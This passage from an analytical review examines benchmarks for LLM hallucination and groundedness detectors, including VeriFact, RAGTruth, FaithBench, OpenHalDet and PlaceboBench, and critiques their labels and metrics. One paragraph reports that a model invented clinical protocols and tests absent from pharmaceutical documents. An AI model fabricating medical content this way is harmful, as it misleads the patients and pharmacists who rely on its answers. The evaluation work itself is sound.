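The largest of these medical labelling efforts comes from Stanford. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's record. It splits the summary into claims, retrieves relevant facts from the record and has an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, judge each claim. In one example, it flagged a summary's claim that doctors had intubated a man because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes showed that they had intubated him for a procedure.

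To test the system, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries about 100 patients. A language model wrote some of the summaries, and the patients' doctors wrote others. Three clinicians judged each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, or nearly two and a half minutes per label.

VeriFact agreed with the final consensus labels up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact therefore checks facts better than the average clinician. But they compared VeriFact with the consensus and each clinician with other clinicians, who also make mistakes. Two clinicians who each match the consensus 94% of the time, and err independently, would agree with each other about 89% of the time. So the average clinician may have matched the consensus slightly more often than VeriFact did.

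Most of the disagreement involved possible errors, which detectors are meant to find. When at least one clinician marked a statement "not supported", agreement fell to between 31% and 34%. If one of three clinicians dissents, only one of the three possible pairs agrees (33%), so these figures suggest that all three rarely marked the same statement "not supported". VeriFact's overall agreement could be high mainly because it recognises obviously correct statements.

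### RAGTruth and its missing errors

Much of the research on groundedness detectors relies on the RAGTruth dataset. According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), it contains 17,790 responses from six 2023 models to 2,965 prompts. The models answered questions, summarised news or described businesses from structured records. Annotators marked every passage that contradicted the source or had no basis in it, and a response usually counts as wrong if it has any marked passage.

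Errors are much more common in the text generated from structured records, which makes the combined score easy to inflate. If a third of the test answers come from that task, a program that flagged all of them and passed everything else would have an F1 of about 0.62, close to the 0.63 that a GPT-4 Turbo judge scored in the comparison by Gerner and colleagues.

The best F1 score in that comparison is 0.84, from RAG-HAT, a large detector trained on RAGTruth. ORION's 0.83 isn't comparable because its precision and sensitivity are simple averages over the three tasks, while RAG-HAT's are calculated from all the answers pooled together. Pooling ORION's results would give an F1 of about 0.78, slightly below LettuceDetect's 0.79.

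A bigger problem is that RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses two attempts to fix this. In the first, RAGTruth++, relabelling 408 answers raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. RAGTruth++ comes from Blue Guardrails, a company that sells a detector (*ragtruth-plus-plus* dataset page).

Yu and colleagues made the second, RAGTruth-Enhance, which covers 2,675 answers. A language model checked the original labels and disagreed with 1,546 (58%). Two of the researchers then reviewed each disagreement. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the old ones. If each case is one answer, the share of answers with an error rises from about 35% to 59%.

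RT4CHART itself is a detector that checks each claim separately. The table shows how it and two other detectors performed on the new labels. The last column is an estimate that assumes 59% of the answers are wrong.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 92% | 78% | 0.85 | 78% |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 99% | 66% | 0.80 | 64% |
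| Vectara's HHEM | 61% | 89% | 0.72 | 75% |
| LettuceDetect | 55% | 91% | 0.68 | 73% |
| Flagging every answer | 100% | 59% | 0.74 | 50% |

RT4CHART's lead in F1 is less meaningful than it looks, because flagging every answer would also beat Vectara and LettuceDetect on that measure. In balanced accuracy, RT4CHART leads Vectara by only about three points. Its main advantage is that it misses 8% of the faulty answers, while Vectara misses 39%. A pharmacy might reasonably prefer RT4CHART for questions about doses, even though it would flag more than a third of the correct answers.

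The new labels deserve some caution because the people who settled the disagreements also built the detector that came first. They reviewed only the answers where a language model's verdict differed from the original label, apart from a check of 70 other labels that found over 98% correct. This procedure could still favour detectors that use language models, as the machine-written labels for TRIVIA+ did.

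### FaithBench's hard cases

Some of the worst published scores come from a test that deliberately leaves out easy cases. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries of news and encyclopedia articles by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran five popular detectors on the summaries and kept the articles where the detectors disagreed most. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then labelled the summaries.

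Every detector had a balanced accuracy between 45% and 58%. This is partly by design. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, two or three of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such cases will be between 40% and 60%. But MiniCheck wasn't one of the five, and its three versions still scored only 51% to 55%, so the summaries must be hard for other reasons too.

People also found these summaries hard to judge. When annotators first labelled them alone, agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 0.75 for summaries that were clearly consistent or clearly wrong, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.58 when they also had to identify "questionable" cases.

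*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tests detectors on FaithBench and three other sets of summaries: AggreFact, RAGTruth's news summaries and TofuEval's meeting summaries. GPT-4o had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 77.4%. On FaithBench alone, OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 68.8%. The paper leaves the questionable and benign cases out of its FaithBench figures, so they can't be compared directly with the original FaithBench results.

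The same tests compared checking a summary claim by claim with checking it all at once. These are average balanced accuracies over the four datasets, using the better of two prompts where a judge read the whole summary:

| Detector | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 67.8% | 58.6% |
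| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini as judge | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 73.0% | 77.4% |

Splitting helped the weaker detectors and hurt the stronger ones, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The judges used different instructions with and without splitting, so splitting may not explain all of the difference.

### What FaithJudge adds

FaithJudge, from the same paper, improves a judge by showing it labelled examples from other summaries of the same article. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article. To check one, FaithJudge gives the judge the other nine, along with the errors people marked in them, the related passages of the article and a label for each error, such as "unwanted" or "benign". With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from 68.8% to 84.0%.

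This only helps with documents that someone has annotated, so 84% isn't an estimate of how well o3-mini would check an unfamiliar text. But many businesses answer questions from the same few documents for years. A pharmacy could have a pharmacist label several answers about its paracetamol leaflet, then show the judge those labelled answers each time a customer asks about the drug. FaithJudge was tested mainly on summaries, so the pharmacy would need to measure the benefit on its own answers.

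### OpenHalDet

Detectors that use a model's own signals need a different kind of test, because they work best on text that the model has just written. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) is one such test. It ran 16 detectors on the outputs of four small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks from 17 datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models.

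| Detector | Question answering | RAGTruth | Multilingual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.74 to 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| MIND (probe) | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.63 to 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.75 |
| Perplexity | 0.67 to 0.76 | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference version | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.71 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 to 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.76 |
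| The model's stated confidence | 0.62 to 0.68 | 0.60 to 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.65 |

Probes did best overall in OpenHalDet, but the ranking varied by task and model. SAPLMA did much better on RAGTruth in OpenHalDet than in PARALLAX, where it scored below chance. One possible reason is that the models in OpenHalDet wrote their own answers to RAGTruth's prompts.

These scores may be optimistic for two reasons. First, GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, so they probably contain many mistakes. Second, none of the more than 500 results in the main table is below 0.50, although dozens are just above it. Some weak detectors should have fallen below 0.50 by chance, so Li and colleagues may have reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round. A developer can't do that without labelled errors to show whether a higher score means an answer is more or less likely to be wrong.

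### PlaceboBench and the commercial services

Microsoft, Google and Amazon don't publish accuracy figures for their groundedness checks, but a competitor, Blue Guardrails, has tested them. *Hallucination Detection Comparison* reports how seven tools, including Blue Guardrails' own, did on PlaceboBench, a set of pharmaceutical questions and answers that the company built in 2026.

The 69 questions are realistic because healthcare professionals had sent them to drug information centres. Seven language models answered each question from official European Medicines Agency documents, producing 483 answers. People then marked the passages that the documents didn't support. Depending on the model, 24% to 65% of the answers contained at least one unsupported passage.

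| Tool | Answers classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Blue Guardrails | 94.4% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 62.3% |
| RAGAS, an open-source framework, with GPT-5.2 as judge | 62.0% |
| Microsoft, Google and MiniCheck | Between 53.6% and 62.3% |
| Vectara's HHEM | 53.6% |

Blue Guardrails points out that flagging every answer would be right about 45% of the time. A program that flagged nothing would be right about 55% of the time, more often than Vectara's tool. Vectara's result partly reflects its threshold, because Blue Guardrails set the thresholds for Vectara, RAGAS and Amazon to maximise F1 rather than accuracy. Microsoft's result covers only 294 of the 483 answers because its service couldn't accept source documents longer than 55,000 characters.

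The tools from Microsoft, Google and MiniCheck also mark the unsupported text, but their F1 scores for finding the right passages were only 22% to 24%. Blue Guardrails' own tool scored 92.3%.

The poor results for the other tools are believable, since the documents were long and technical, and detectors do badly on such text in other studies too. The result for the company's own tool needs independent confirmation, because the tool matched the labels more often than individual annotators did in TRIVIA+ and more often than VeriFact's clinicians agreed with one another. PlaceboBench's errors may be unusually clear, but the company also wrote the rules for labelling them, and a tool that applies the same rules would have an advantage over tools that define unsupported claims differently.

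Guardrails AI, an unrelated vendor with a similar name, got a similar result from its own test. Its *AI Guardrails Index* ranks two of the company's checkers first and describes Google's and Microsoft's services as less accurate. Both vendors may be right about the cloud services, but winning its maker's test isn't a good reason to choose a tool.

### Whether stronger judges have closed the gap

Judge models have improved greatly at other tasks since 2024, but their scores as detectors have barely changed. On LLM-AggreFact, GPT-4 scored 75.3% in 2024. The leader in November 2026 scored 79.5% on a slightly larger version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8% on a sample of it. On RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol and the much cheaper Decider tied at 82.7%. PlaceboBench's RAGAS result shows that a recent judge can do badly on difficult documents.

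Labeling mistakes in the tests may be hiding some of the progress. Suppose RAGTruth-Enhance's labels are right and every error marked in the original RAGTruth labels is real. About 37% of the answers originally labeled as grounded would then contain an error. A perfect detector would flag them all, and each flag would be scored as a false alarm under the original labels. Its specificity would be 63% and its balanced accuracy about 82%, slightly less than Sol's and Decider's scores.

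The tie between those two models could therefore be misleading. Sol flagged far more of the answers originally labeled as grounded than Decider did, and many of those extra flags could mark errors that the annotators missed. Under the same assumptions, Sol would catch between 56% and 88% of the faulty answers, and Decider would catch at most 44%. Checking this would require running both models against the new labels.

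A stricter judge isn't always better, however. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the newer and more expensive GLM-4.7, RT4CHART missed almost no errors but flagged about 72% of correct answers in RAGTruth-Enhance, by the same estimate as in the table. On the smaller RAGTruth++, the change raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.89. Whether GLM-4.7 is an improvement depends on which dataset's labels are more accurate and how common errors are in the text a developer needs to check.

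### Long documents

Detectors get worse as the source document gets longer. Chen and colleagues divided TRIVIA+ by the length of the source and calculated F1 for each group:

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

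Errors may be rarer in the long documents, which would lower F1 and could explain part of the drop. But 5,000 characters is only about 800 words, and many companies' manuals are far longer. The judge performed best, which is a reason to prefer one for long sources. A developer using a small classifier could instead retrieve the relevant passages first, as ORION does, but might miss a condition elsewhere in the document.

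Some detectors can't process long sources. Chen and colleagues also tested ReDeEP, which uses a model's internal attention values. It failed on 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers because the sources were too long. A published score that excludes such answers will be too favourable.

### Newer models and other languages

Most of the human labels are for older models' writing, so it is hard to tell whether detectors do worse on newer models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* offers an indirect comparison. AggreFact's summaries come from models that predate ChatGPT, and RAGTruth's come from 2023 models. The large version of AlignScore, when given whole summaries, had a balanced accuracy of 73% on AggreFact and 53% on RAGTruth. GPT-4o, with one of the paper's prompts, scored 80% and 85%. Small classifiers may therefore transfer poorly to newer text, although the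 two datasets also differ in other ways.

*LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth with answers from newer models, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two Qwen2.5 models, but another Qwen2.5 model labeled them. A detector's score on those answers therefore partly measures how well it agrees with Qwen.

Newer models still make plenty of errors on hard material. AI-Radar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest hallucination rate of the models tested on PlaceboBench. It tended to invent clinical protocols or tests absent from the documents, perhaps to make its answers more complete. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 hallucinated less. A pharmacy can't assume that a more capable chatbot will reproduce the information in the pharmacy's leaflets more accurately.

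There is even less evidence on languages other than English. RAGTruth, FaithBench and TRIVIA+ are in English, and the multilingual part of OpenHalDet consists of multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a paragraph of advice. On those questions, stated confidence was close to useless for three of the four models, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.52, while the MIND probe scored 0.72 to 0.75. These scores are averages over many languages, so a detector could fail completely in one of them without the average showing it. A pharmacy with Spanish-speaking customers would have to collect and label Spanish answers itself to find out how well a detector works on them.

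Nobody wrote the answers in these tests to slip past a detector, so accuracy could be lower against deliberate evasion.

### Sensitivity to severe errors

None of these studies separately measures how many severe errors a detector catches, although that matters most for safety. They could have used the severity scales that doctors apply to clinical notes and medical advice. OpenAI's web-based judge distinguishes major errors from minor ones, but the company published only a single agreement figure for it.

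FaithJudge's results come closest, because FaithBench separates unwanted errors from benign additions, which are unsupported but true or reasonable. With o3-mini as the judge, it flagged these shares of the summaries:

| Human label | Summaries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

The judge flagged unwanted errors twice as often as benign additions, which is encouraging. But "unwanted" covers any contradiction or unsupported falsehood, so the measure treats a wrong football score and a wrong drug dose as equal.

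RAGTruth's labels have a similar limitation, since "evident" and "subtle" describe how plainly an error departs from the source, not how much harm it could do. A wrong dose and a wrong price would both be evident conflicts, although only the wrong dose could kill someone. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* merges all the error types into one label, as most studies do, and acknowledges that this discards information about individual errors.

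*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* accounts for importance by having doctors list the key facts that a hospital summary must contain. A jury of language models then checks whether each fact is there, so it can also detect omissions. The jury's agreement with the majority of seven doctors was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. The method works when someone can list the key facts in advance. A pharmacy could do so for its most common questions, but not for every question a customer might ask. For paracetamol, the daily limit and the warning about other products would be at the top of the list.

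A study of severe errors would need many more labelled answers than existing studies have. To estimate a detector's sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 60 severe errors. If one answer in 100 contains such an error, they would have to label about 6,000 answers, compared with the 483 in PlaceboBench.
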